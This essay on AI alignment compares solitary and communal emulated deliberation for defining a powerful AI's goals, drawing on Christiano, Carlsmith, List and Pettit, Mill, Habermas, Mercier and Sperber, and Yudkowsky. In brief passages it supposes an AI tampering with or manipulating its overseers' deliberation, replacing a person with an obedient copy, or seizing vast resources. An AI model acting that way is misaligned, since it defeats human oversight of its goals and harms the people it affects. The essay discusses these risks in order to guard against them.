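# One Emulated Thinker or a Community: Who Should Do the Long Deliberating?

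## The choice between one simulated thinker and several

An emulation is a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, have proposed using emulations to work out what a very powerful AI should aim at. An emulated person would spend centuries or longer, by their own sense of time, thinking about what is good, and the AI would then act on their conclusions. The scheme's designers have to decide whether that person thinks alone or among other emulated people. This could change the conclusions, since solitude and company both affect what people believe and care about.

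Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so the evidence on solitude and company comes from people with bodies, who sleep and grow old. They talk with one another for hours or decades, but never for a thousand years.

### What emulation permits

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes two routes to machine intelligence: emulation, which replicates a human brain in great detail, and writing intelligent algorithms by hand. An operator could do things with an emulated person that are impossible with a living one. The operator could copy the program, so that two people wake with the same memories and values and grow apart only as their experiences differ. The operator could also pause the program for a decade without the person noticing, or run it at a thousand times ordinary speed, so that the person lives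 through a thousand years in one calendar year. If the person breaks down in the three-hundredth year, the operator could return to a state saved in the two-hundredth and try again in different surroundings.

An operator who restarts the emulation whenever its conclusions look wrong is in effect choosing the conclusions, and the long reflection then adds little to what the operator already believed. A restart rule would have to respond to signs of mental breakdown and ignore the content of the person's views, but the two are not always easy to tell apart.

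An emulated brain also needs something to see and hear. Bostrom argues in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* that the simulated surroundings need only enough detail that the people inside, behaving normally, notice no irregularities. Companions are harder to simulate. Anyone who can sustain a philosophical argument for a century has to be another emulation or something about as capable, so a community takes roughly one brain's worth of computing power per member. The proposal that started this debate ignores this requirement because it assumes unlimited computing power.

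### Christiano's proposal

The case for using an emulated thinker starts from the difficulty of writing down human values. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm consider a future AI with a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every state of affairs. Nobody knows how to state one that captures what people care about. Indirect normativity offers a way around this problem by pointing the AI to a process that would work out what is good, instead of stating its goal directly. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* entry gives the example of defining the goal by what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

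Bostrom coined the term "indirect normativity." *A formalization of indirect normativity*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), was an early attempt to make the idea exact. His construction has three parts.

It begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain. The model need not come from a scan. One method is to put a person in a closed room, record everything that goes in and everything the person does in response, and define the model as the simplest one consistent with the record. (Bostrom's name for this was the "crypt". Christiano later thought that other methods had mostly superseded it.)

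The scheme then places the modelled person in an environment with a computer of practically unlimited power and as much time as the work needs. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay critical of the scheme, describes this as centuries of reflection on the nature of the good.

Whatever the person produces then defines the AI's goal. The essay compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below some enormous figure, which is an exact definition even though nobody can carry out the calculation. The AI does not need the exact answer to begin. It can start on weak hardware with a rough guess about what the person would conclude, and improve the guess as it grows more capable. A reader can already guess, for example, that the person would not recommend torture. One worry is that rough guesses might not be good enough, and that an AI seeking an exact answer might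 consume vast resources to get it.

In Christiano's version, the output is technically a single number, not a list of goals. The person inside can write a calculation whose result depends on how the AI behaves, and the AI acts to make that result as high as possible. But if the AI could influence the person's thinking, it would have a reason to steer them towards a calculation that is easy to score well on. The simulated world therefore has to stay sealed, at least until the person understands enough to let the AI in safely.

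Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that the designer's seemingly technical choices are moral choices. One is whether the simulated thinker should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, but the capacity to suffer is part of what lets people sympathize with others who suffer, and a mind that has not known hunger for three hundred years may come to care less about it. Choosing which brain to simulate and how long to run it raises the same difficulty. Whether the thinker has company is another such choice, and probably one of the more important,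 because most people do their moral thinking in conversation or with an audience in mind.

The abstract of the 2012 post doesn't specify whether the thinker would have company, and readers have described the scheme in different ways. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it as using a single brain, and suggests simulating many brains and looking for a consensus to make the choice of person less controversial. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply to a post in which Christiano presented the idea on the forum LessWrong, describes it as handing the work to "a group of human uploads", or emulations. (The reply objects to handing the work over. It would have researchers identify the human decision procedure through neuroscience and then idealize it by its own criteria, so nobody would need to deliberate for centuries.) The two readings can be reconciled, because a person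 with unlimited computing power and a working model of their own brain could run copies of themselves. A scheme that started with one thinker could therefore become a group whenever the thinker wanted, unless the designer forbade copying.

Christiano later moved to a version in which real people do the deliberating. The AI keeps them safe, lets them deliberate however they like, preserves as many options as it can in the meantime, and does what they want once they have worked it out. This avoids having to define a hypothetical process formally. But the deliberation is no longer sealed off from the AI, which now shares a world with the people deliberating and could tamper with them.

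His tentative remedy was a scoring rule. At short intervals, say every hour, people look at who they have become and judge what share of their value the change has cost them. At the end, when they are much wiser than the original AI, they score the outcome between 0 (a barren universe) and 1 (the best possible use of it). The AI's utility is the product of everything:

utility = (1 − loss in hour 1) × (1 − loss in hour 2) × … × final score

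Christiano multiplied the hourly scores instead of adding them so that later good hours could not make up for a disaster. If the AI killed someone and put an obedient replacement in their place, the product would stay near zero however many good hours followed. Small losses also compound. If each hour lowered the product by a thousandth of one percent, it would be about 92 percent after a year and below 0.02 percent after a century. Christiano expected most hourly losses to be exceptionally small, and thought this way of combining the scores had many problems. Still, the arithmetic gives some sense of how little drift is acceptable in a very long deliberation. The defence against tampering also requires whoever judges each hour to understand everything relevant that the AI understands. Otherwise, the AI could change them in ways they would miss.

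The people in this later version choose their own company, and most would presumably want some. But over a long enough period, many of them might move to emulations for the speed, and they would then face the same question again in deciding how to live as emulations.

### Four ways to arrange the thinking

The simplest arrangement is one emulated person who reflects alone for a long subjective time. They could have every book ever written and a computer that answers technical questions, and they could keep notes to argue with later, but they would have no one with independent reasons to disagree with them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's image of a solitary ghost is a version of this arrangement.

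Copies of one person can also keep each other company, and one proposal would run 1,000 of them. Because they all start with the same values, they avoid the dispute over whose values to admit. But they also start with the same blind spots, so they tend to make the same mistakes. It is hard to say how much they would diverge over time. After a century spent on different subjects, two copies might disagree about as much as siblings do, or every argument that convinces one might immediately convince the other.

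A designer could emulate a group of different people. They would bring different knowledge and, with luck, make different errors. They would also have different values, so some of what looks like inquiry would be bargaining. The designer's choice of members may settle much of the result before they start deliberating. Copies of one person and different people both count as a community if they talk to one another while they reflect.

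The remaining arrangement has people think separately before they exchange views. They could be copies or strangers, but each must reach and record a position before hearing anyone else's. This is easier to enforce with emulations than with living people, because an operator can run each mind in a separate environment and connect them on a fixed date. After that, they are a community like any other, unless the operator separates them again.

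### What would make one arrangement better

One test is whether the deliberation stays faithful to the starting values. It fails this test if there is value drift, a change in what a person cares about that the person at the start would not endorse. Many changes are not drift, since someone who enters the simulation hoping to learn expects to leave with different opinions. But it is hard to find out what the starting person would endorse, because the later views may rest on arguments that take decades to follow. A copy saved on the first day could hear those arguments, but by the time it understood them, it would no longer be the same person.

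It is also unclear what the starting values are. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that no satisfactory definition of human values exists and that the ordinary notion of a preference will not serve as one. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* goes further, suggesting that people's fundamental norms do little to determine their actual moral views, and that much of the rest comes from their environment and the status games they play. If that is right, a person's starting values depend partly on the people around them. Both isolating the person and giving them a new community would then change those values, so neither setting is neutral. A group of different people would also have to settle whose starting values count.

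Staying sane is different from keeping the same values. A deliberator could stay lucid for ten thousand years but stop caring about everything they once loved, or keep every old loyalty but lose the ability to follow an argument. They are sane if they can still reason, remember and notice their own mistakes. The loss of these abilities is hard to detect from inside, and may be just as hard to detect from outside, because a person who has thought about ethics for a thousand years might well sound odd to us even if nothing were wrong with them. If the deliberation is only a definition that the AI reasons about and never runs, nobody can observe the deliberator.

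Openness to correction concerns what happens after a conclusion has formed. Entrenchment occurs when even strong new objections no longer move the people who hold a conclusion. A settled view alone does not show entrenchment, since people also stop changing their minds when they have found a good answer. Being too easily persuaded is also a fault. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, an objection inspired by Christiano's proposal, describes possible worlds that look wonderful on inspection but conceal something dreadful. Anyone who searches through enough possible worlds will find some of these, and inspecting them carefully makes things worse because the inspector gets drawn in. A deliberator who follows every persuasive argument would be easy to mislead in this way.

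### Accuracy without a moral truth

Accuracy seems the most natural test, but it is the hardest to define. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On that view, an arrangement is accurate to the extent that its conclusions are close to the truth. But no one has a list of moral truths to check those conclusions against, and some philosophers argue that evolution shaped human moral intuitions in ways that did not track moral truth. If they are right, a thousand years spent refining those intuitions might not bring anyone closer to the truth, even if moral truths exist.

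If there is instead no moral truth independent of the people deliberating, the right answer is usually defined as what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. But people who disagree about whether the person should reflect alone or with others disagree about which conditions are ideal. If the right answer is by definition what the person would conclude alone, then the lone deliberator cannot be wrong, and a community errs whenever it differs. Defining the right answer as the community's conclusion makes the community infallible instead. A designer can't use either definition to choose between the arrangements, because each already assumes that one of them is right.

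Christiano faced a related difficulty in *Implementing our considered judgment*. He imagined a function that returns the "right" answer to any question, and a machine that asks the function what to do. He conceded that it is far from clear what the right answer is, and said he would settle for a very good one, since a very good machine could design a better successor. This lowers the standard but still leaves it undefined. The comment on metaethical AI describes the 2012 design's greater agnosticism about the nature of morality as an advantage. That agnosticism makes it easier to write down an AI's goal, but it is less useful for comparing two ways of deliberating, which requires a standard outside both.

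Part of such a standard applies even without moral realism. A deliberator must answer many questions that are not themselves moral, such as whether fish feel pain, what a policy would do over five hundred years, or whether a proof is valid. Wrong answers to these questions are mistakes whatever one thinks about moral realism, and a person who learned that a moral conclusion rested on one would normally want to reconsider it. Psychologists who compare individuals with groups mostly measure accuracy on questions with known answers, so their results bear much more directly on these questions than on the final verdict about what is good.

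Agreement between separate runs is another possible standard, though a weak one. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers the possibility that one utility function stands out so clearly that almost any thinker would find it given enough time. It judges this too uncertain to stake the future on, and warns that an AI pursuing a goal only slightly different from the right one could produce a very different world. With emulation, an operator could test for agreement by starting the same person from the same saved state, once alone and once in company, and comparing the answers. A match would be some evidence that the arrangement had not determined the result, but only weak evidence that the result was right, because the same brain has the same blind spots in every run. A mismatch would mean that at least one answer depended on the setting, and the designer would have to choose between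 them with no further deliberation to appeal to.

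## The case for a single thinker

The clearest reason for trusting a solitary thinker comes from Carlsmith, although he was not designing an alignment scheme. In an essay on idealized values, he describes an imaginary adviser he sometimes consults, a ghost version of himself. The ghost has unlimited time, energy and patience. It can go anywhere in space and time, and it can change one detail of history, watch what follows, then rewind and change another. But it isn't much smarter than Carlsmith, can't understand anything his own brain couldn't, and can't rewrite its own mind. It also works alone, talking to nobody and making no copies of itself.

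These limits make Carlsmith trust the ghost more, because he can picture it and feels he knows what he is dealing with. He contrasts it with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is made of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe warns that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. The ghost is much less likely to leave him in that doubt, since he could in principle understand anything it understands.

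A designer has a similar problem checking an emulation's conclusions. With one deliberator, the designer can compare the person before and after deliberating. A community would develop its own customs, factions and vocabulary, and an outsider might have to understand all of them to judge whether a change in values was reasonable. Carlsmith also imagines a whole civilization of ghosts, and becomes less confident in its values as it grows more alien.

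Companions can also persuade the deliberator, and Carlsmith finds it hard to say when persuasion is legitimate. One test he considers is whether the method would have worked regardless of its content. An orator who could convince his listeners of anything fails that test. But a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists might pass, since it could be free of falsehoods and work only because of its content. A lone deliberator would hear no orators but could still read the novel, unless the designer kept it out of the library, in which case the designer would be shaping the result.

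This argument for solitude depends on the thinker staying recognizable. Carlsmith can stipulate that his ghost never runs out of patience, but a designer can't do that for an emulated person. One reader of the essay would trust a wiser version of himself only within the conditions human minds evolved for. He expected judgment to fail outside them, and a thousand years alone is far from those conditions. Carlsmith also relies on his ghost less than an alignment scheme would rely on its thinker. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen, but he would still make the decision himself, whereas under Christiano's 2012 design, the AI adopts whatever goal the thinker produces.

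### Status and persuasive companions

People in a group may hold an opinion because it pleases their friends or makes them look clever, whether or not it is right. Carlsmith imagines his ghosts as "outside of society", where they do little signalling of this kind. In a closed community that lasted for centuries, the social pressure could be severe. Someone who had defended a theory for two hundred years in front of the same forty people would find it embarrassing to give up, whereas a lone thinker could drop it without anyone knowing.

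Groups also tend to listen to the wrong people. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), a paper on judgment in groups, notes that experts can sometimes demonstrate that they are right, but that this is arguably rare in organizations. More often, confidence and talkativeness mislead people about who the expert is. Moral questions seem even harder to settle by demonstration. A community of emulations would have centuries to learn which members tend to be right about questions with checkable answers, which might help. But it would get no such feedback on its moral conclusions, so a confident member could dominate those indefinitely.

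Solitude may not remove the desire for status, however. When a commenter asked whether the ghost would inherit this desire, Carlsmith replied that it would start with as much as he has. But he said it could pursue only odd forms of status, such as the admiration of imagined peers, and he expected it to care less about his own standing once it saw him as one creature among many. The commenter saw no reason to idealize himself in that way. Even without rivals present, an emulated person could still want posterity's admiration, and they might find it harder than the ghost to forget an audience because they would know that their conclusions would shape everyone else's future.

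### The trouble with combining views

A group that still disagrees at the end of its deliberation needs a rule for combining its members' views into one result, and it can't easily choose that rule itself. As Carlsmith points out, if a group is split over voting procedures, telling it to vote on the matter using the best procedure doesn't help.

Even groups that agree on a rule can run into trouble. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The judges vote as follows:

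| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, yet a majority accepts that there was a contract, a majority accepts that the defendant breached it, and a majority rejects the liability that follows. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but wins if it votes only on the conclusion. Three emulations could face this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, if they voted on whether fish feel pain, whether pain matters morally in a creature with no sense of its future, and whether the AI should therefore protect fish.

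In another, more extreme example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support this only if they believe that the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each claim, so if the group bases its decision on the majority view of each claim, it will buy the device.

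The problem extends beyond majority voting. In a companion paper, List and Pettit (2004) set out three conditions that a rule for combining judgments might be expected to meet. It should work for any combination of individually rational views, give every member equal weight, and decide each proposition only from the members' votes on that proposition, treating all propositions alike. They had proved that no rule meeting all three can guarantee group judgments that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them. The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem about preferences, which generalizes a problem with ranking three or more options. If one member ranks three futures x, y, z, another y, z, x and a third z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

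A group can escape List and Pettit's result by giving up one of the conditions. It can vote only on premises, which means treating conclusions differently from other propositions. It can let one member decide everything, which produces consistent judgments if that member is consistent, but this gives up equal weight and puts a single thinker in charge. Majority voting also works if the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then always includes the person in the middle, so the group's judgments are the same as that person's. The three judges can't form such a line. Each is outvoted two to one on a different question, with Judge 3 outvoted on liability, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

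A community that deliberated for centuries would face this problem repeatedly, because each new decision would have to fit with the old ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide.

This is a serious advantage for the lone thinker if the community ends in disagreement and has to vote. If discussion brings everyone to the same view, there is nothing to combine. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no judgments, not degrees of confidence, and assumes that each individual is already consistent, which no actual person is. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano noted that a human is not a single coherent entity, so different ways of idealizing one person could strike different balances between their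 conflicting desires. He thought this problem was more obvious in groups, where early steps can change who holds power, but still important for individuals. A lone thinker also has to settle such conflicts, but can at least abandon an old judgment without overruling a colleague.

### Rawls's single chooser

A community might add little to a single thinker if its members would all reason to the same conclusion. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides from each of them their own class, talents and idea of a good life, so none of them can tailor the principles to their own advantage. Since they all have the same information and reason in the same way, the same arguments convince them all. Rawls inferred that we can view their agreement as the choice of one person selected at random.

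The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry explains that Rawls conceived of the choice as a general agreement among representatives of a society's members, whereas earlier philosophers had appealed to one person's judgment. He was therefore not recommending solitary deliberation. The encyclopedia also discusses the objection that the choice is not really social, because one representative could make it. Habermas thought that citizens should do this reasoning together. Munoz-Dardé, in *Equality & Justification*, argues that people often misread Rawls as drawing a conclusion dictated by rational choice theory.

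The single-chooser reading of Rawls, which critics raise as a fault, helps the case for a lone deliberator. If everyone would choose alike, a designer can emulate one of them and avoid the bargaining. But Rawls's people are interchangeable only because the veil of ignorance hides their differences. Emulated people remember who they are, and the scheme is supposed to preserve what they care about, so two strangers with their own religions and childhoods might not agree. The argument fits newly made copies of one person much better, though their shared blind spots make their agreement weak evidence that they are right.

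### How much of a crowd one mind can supply

An obvious drawback of thinking alone is that other people's errors can't offset the thinker's own. When several people estimate a quantity, some guess too high and others too low, so the average tends to be more accurate than a typical guess. One person can get some of this benefit by averaging two guesses of their own. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* describes this "wisdom of the inner crowd" as similar to the benefit of consulting other people, but smaller.

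In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked people the same general-knowledge questions twice. Averaging the two answers improved accuracy, and a delay between them increased the gain. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that after the delay people had partly forgotten their first answer and the facts behind it, so the second answer depended less on the first.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig tried to get the benefit without the wait. They relied on the fact that averaging helps most when two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the truth is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is no better on average than picking one at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 are off by the same amounts but average to 95. So the second guess can be considerably worse than the first and still be useful.

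They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. About half the students later dated the events again without special instructions. The others looked at their first answers, assumed these were wrong, thought of reasons why, and made a second estimate on that basis. Herzog and Hertwig measured how far averaging reduced the error of a student's first estimate:

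| What the first estimate was averaged with | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same student's repeated estimate | 0.3 |
| The same student's estimate after arguing against the first | 4.1 |
| Another student's first estimate | 7.1 |

Arguing with oneself improved accuracy a little over half as much as asking someone else, although about a quarter of the students who tried it became less accurate. Herzog and Hertwig saw similar gains when people forecast a Swiss election twice, once from their own perspective and once from that of someone unlike them. A lone deliberator could do this routinely and spend a decade building the best case against each conclusion.

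The instructions may not have caused the improvement. *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, a critique of the Basel experiment, points out that people may repeat an answer when they sense they can't improve it. The difference between the two groups disappears under accuracy measures that don't depend on how often people repeat themselves. The more general claim that averaging one person's estimates improves accuracy has wider support. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list eight publications that support it, the oldest from 1932.

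The largest test used a promotion at a Dutch casino chain. In 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors guessed how many small objects were in a transparent container, for a prize of €100,000 each year. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed about 1.2 million guesses. They divided the error in each guess into a bias that everyone shares (μ), a bias peculiar to the person, and random noise that changes from guess to guess. If the personal bias has variance τ² across people and the noise has variance σ², the expected squared errors are:

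average of one guess each from T people = μ² + (τ² + σ²) / T

average of t guesses from one person = μ² + τ² + σ² / t

More guesses from one person reduce only the noise, so the personal bias τ² remains however many guesses they make. Setting the two expressions equal shows that infinitely many guesses from one person are as accurate as single guesses from 1 + σ²/τ² people. In the casino data, the variance of personal bias was about twice that of the noise, so infinitely many guesses from one person would be about as accurate as single guesses from one and a half people.

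Averaging a player's two guesses reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 percent when they were made at the same moment, and by about 30 percent when they were made more than five weeks apart. The players chose when to guess, so other differences between them may explain part of the extra reduction, and an earlier replication of Vul and Pashler's study had found no benefit from delay. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that even with unlimited delays, one person's guesses would be worth slightly less than those of two people.

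These figures also apply, with some caution, to a community of copies. New copies share the original's personal bias, so on questions of this kind a thousand copies would give roughly a thousand guesses from one person, and the lone thinker loses little by working without them. Adding even one different person could help more than adding the copies, at least until the copies had lived apart long enough to develop their own biases. However, even a crowd of different people would keep the shared bias μ, and in 2015 the guesses centred on a number 86 percent too high.

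Estimating the number of casino chips in a container is very different from working out what is good. Personal bias in the container contests came from sources such as eyesight and a poor grasp of geometry. A person with a thousand years could study geometry, which might reduce a bias that averaging their own guesses would not. But van Dolder and van den Assem expect most real problems to have more sources of personal bias than theirs did, which would make other people more valuable.

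They also mention that averaging one's own estimates can make sense in strictly personal matters, where nobody else knows enough to estimate well. This possible exception may be the lone thinker's best reply. If the question is what this particular person would value after reflection, a stranger who reports their own values is answering a different question. Averaging the two answers would produce a compromise without bringing either person closer to the truth about themselves. This reply is much weaker for the factual questions on which moral conclusions depend.

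### Faults that a whole person brings along

MetaEthical.AI, a proposal to program an AI with a theory of moral reasoning and have it extrapolate from that, objects that Christiano's 2012 design simulates too much. Emulating a whole person includes their moral reasoning along with every bias that interferes with it. The emulation might stagnate in its moral blind spots. Its strange circumstances might drive it subtly insane, or it might gradually become a different person whose values no longer reflect the original's. The proposal accepts that clever safeguards could reduce these dangers, but expects them to introduce other distortions. Choosing a better person would not be enough either, since even the most virtuous people in history had moral flaws that are glaring in hindsight.

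Most of this also applies to a community, because each member is a whole-person emulation. Different people may offset one another's personal biases, as the casino players did, but they can't offset the ones they share. Some biases, such as those from status games, would probably get worse in a group.

Groups can stagnate too. Many societies accepted slavery for centuries, although they were full of intelligent people who talked to one another every day. But a lone thinker also has nobody to point out assumptions they have never thought to question. Someone in a community might do that, though it would help only if the others were willing to listen.

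Groups share only part of the risk of insanity. Any emulation would have to cope with extreme age and with knowing that an operator can pause or copy it. A lone emulation would also have to cope with total isolation, and the effects of solitary confinement on prisoners are a reason to take that strain seriously. Under either arrangement, an emulation could gradually change into someone else, since attitudes can become more extreme through private thought as well as conversation.

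The author's alternative would avoid emulating anyone, but it needs a theory that can separate correct moral reasoning from the distortions around it. The author concedes that building such a theory into an AI may be a brittle approach. Without such a theory, a designer must choose people to emulate. The objection about flawed individuals is then strongest against a single thinker, because if the designer chooses badly, no one else can disagree.

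## The case for a community

John Stuart Mill believed that nobody had ever become wise by thinking alone. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he asks why human opinions aren't worse, given how badly most people judge anything that isn't self-evident. His answer is that people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. Experience isn't enough, because people need discussion to work out what it means. He concludes that a person's judgment deserves trust only while the means of correcting it are close at hand. A lone deliberator has no discussion, and one living in a sealed simulation also gets little new experience.

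### Meeting people who disagree

Mill thought hearing from opponents matters more in some subjects than in others. In geometry all the argument is on one side, so students can learn the proofs without meeting anyone who denies the theorems. In morals, religion and politics, he thought three-quarters of the argument for a disputed opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems to favour its rivals. Someone who can't do that has no good reason to prefer their own opinion. If Mill is right, a thousand years alone would help an emulated person much more with mathematics than with the question of what is good.

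A lone deliberator could try to make up for this by reading every opponent who ever wrote. Mill thought people must hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers, who supply refutations along with the arguments. Books by sincere believers would partly meet this requirement. But a dead author can't correct a reader who misunderstands, and after a century or two the deliberator would raise objections that no author had foreseen.

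Mill did allow a substitute for real opponents. Where an important truth has none left, he wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent. He admired Socrates's dialogues as a way of doing this. He also admired the debating exercises of medieval schools, but with reservations, because their premises came from authority. A lone deliberator could hold similar debates in their head, and this might help, just as the Basel students seemed to benefit from arguing against their own estimates. But an imagined opponent knows only what the deliberator knows, and Mill turned to this method only when real opponents were lacking.

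He also thought that if nobody attacks a true belief, people keep repeating the words but gradually forget what they mean. The Christians of his day sincerely said that they should give all they had to the poor, but looked to their neighbours to decide how much to give. This could be a serious problem for someone whose conclusions an AI will carry out. A deliberator might decide in the first century of deliberation that cruelty is wrong, never have to defend the view again, and in the ninth give the AI a phrase they no longer fully understand.

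Not every community would help. Mill observed that people who lack confidence in their own judgment tend to trust "the world", by which they mean their own party, church or social class. He added that the same causes that make someone an Anglican in London would have made them a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. In a sealed community, the other members are the whole world, and nobody will question an assumption they all share. Mill's argument therefore supports a group of different people much more than a group of copies. His evidence is also limited to people with ordinary lifespans, who didn't have a thousand years to find their own mistakes.

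### Habermas's objection to the single chooser

Mill thought a lone thinker was likely to be wrong. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that even a lone thinker who happened to be right would not have justified a moral rule, because justification is something people do together. On his account, a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion where anyone may speak or question any claim, and nobody uses force or threats.

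Rawls's single chooser leaves this discussion out. Habermas thought people should know who they are, rather than choose behind a veil of ignorance, and should learn how a proposal looks from one another's positions. He also thought people can misunderstand their own needs, because they interpret them through the values of their culture, and need others to challenge those interpretations.

Suppose a lone emulation thinks of every objection a farmer in Peru might make to a plan and finds a good answer to each. For Habermas, this still doesn't justify the plan to the farmer, who hasn't had a chance to speak. Someone who favors a lone thinker could reply that a patient enough one might predict what the farmer would say. But people often change their minds during a conversation, and the prediction would have to include those changes.

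This objection also applies to most emulated communities. The AI's actions would affect everyone alive and everyone born later, so forty emulated people who deliberate on their behalf are in much the same position as Rawls's chooser. Habermas's view fits Christiano's later version better, because in that version the real people the AI protects do the deliberating.

### Why a mind might need someone to answer

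The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a psychological explanation for much of what Mill noticed. According to their argumentative theory of reasoning, the human ability to find and weigh reasons evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge whether to be persuaded, rather than to help individuals discover the truth by themselves.

These two tasks call for different standards. A speaker trying to convince someone looks for reasons on their own side and can stop at the first passable one, because if it is weak, the listener will object and the speaker can look for a better one. The listener could lose a lot by accepting a bad argument, so they examine it more carefully. People therefore judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own. On this theory, confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, works fairly well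 when two people disagree, since each searches for the arguments on one side and checks the other's. Psychologists usually treat the bias as a defect. Heterodox Academy's *All Minus One*, which introduces Mill's argument to modern readers, similarly recommends finding people with a different confirmation bias and letting them criticize your ideas.

A lone deliberator would hold their own arguments to the lenient standard and seldom apply the strict one. Over a thousand years, they would accumulate lightly checked reasons for what they already believed, and would probably become more confident without becoming more accurate. An operator might reduce this problem by showing them an argument they wrote fifty years earlier without revealing who wrote it. If they had forgotten it, they might judge it as strictly as a stranger's.

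Like Mill's argument, the theory favours a community only when its members disagree, so copies are a difficult case for it. Two copies who had come to disagree would have reason to examine each other's arguments closely. But if a thousand copies already agreed, each would hear 999 others argue for a view they all held, and would have little reason to check their arguments.

The theory is also about what reasoning evolved to do, which doesn't settle what a person can train themselves to do. Mathematicians, for example, often find errors in their own proofs. Much of the support for the theory comes from experiments in which groups solve puzzles with provable answers, which moral questions rarely have.

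### Three proposed communities

The best-known proposal to include other people is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted an AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The last condition means that the AI should not work out who a person would become if they made their decisions alone in a padded cell. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to include people's effects on one another because this would be more accurate, and because some social influences make people nicer. The AI could still leave out influences that people would judge not worth having, such as the most appealing trashy talk show.

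This is a community only in a loose sense, because nobody has to be emulated. The AI would predict in broad terms how billions of people would change one another, and Yudkowsky hoped it could do this without running simulations detailed enough to be conscious. Where it couldn't predict the result, it would leave options open.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to judge people's wishes by their coherence rather than by a simple majority vote. Coherence depends on how many people agree, how strongly they feel and how settled their views are. A weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That might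 not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Before publishing the essay, he had doubts about building these rules in from the start, because a group that has to compromise on everything will find it almost impossible to stop, even if it should.

Carlsmith's ghost civilization begins with a solitary ghost, whose limits he removes. The ghost can now copy itself, use any technology, invite in any human who has lived or might live, and create new people. It can also modify its own mind while copies supervise. The ghosts can set up a parliament or build a galaxy-sized brain, and when they have finished, they report what they value. Carlsmith doesn't say how they should reach agreement, and he wonders whether they would find good ways to cooperate. He can leave this open because he treats the ghosts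 as advisers. An AI that had to obey them would need a way to determine which ghosts' report to follow.

The proposal for 1,000 copies comes from an argument on LessWrong about whether Yudkowsky's extrapolation would reach any definite answer. During his 2008 series of posts on metaethics, a reader called Marcello objected that someone's mood when they hear an argument can affect whether they trust it, so small accidents could lead the same person to very different values. In reply, a user called orthonormal described a family of procedures and gave one example. The AI's designers would emulate 1,000 copies of Christiano, who would live together in comfort, never die, and discuss what the AI should do with the universe. Once a large supermajority supported a feasible plan, the AI would carry it out. The plan could include handing later decisions to another such group.

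In that reply, orthonormal accepts that slightly different versions of the procedure might lead to very different futures, but thinks a version picked at random would still give a pretty good outcome. This argument depends heavily on trusting the original person. If almost any group of Christianos would choose well, a single Christiano might too, and the main benefit of the other 999 would be to outvote any who had gone wrong.

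| Proposal | Who takes part | How they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's extrapolation | Everyone alive, as the AI predicts they would develop together | Broad agreement, weighted by strength and clarity; less needed to prevent than to act |
| Carlsmith's ghost civilization | Copies of one person, plus anyone they invite or create | Whatever the ghosts choose |
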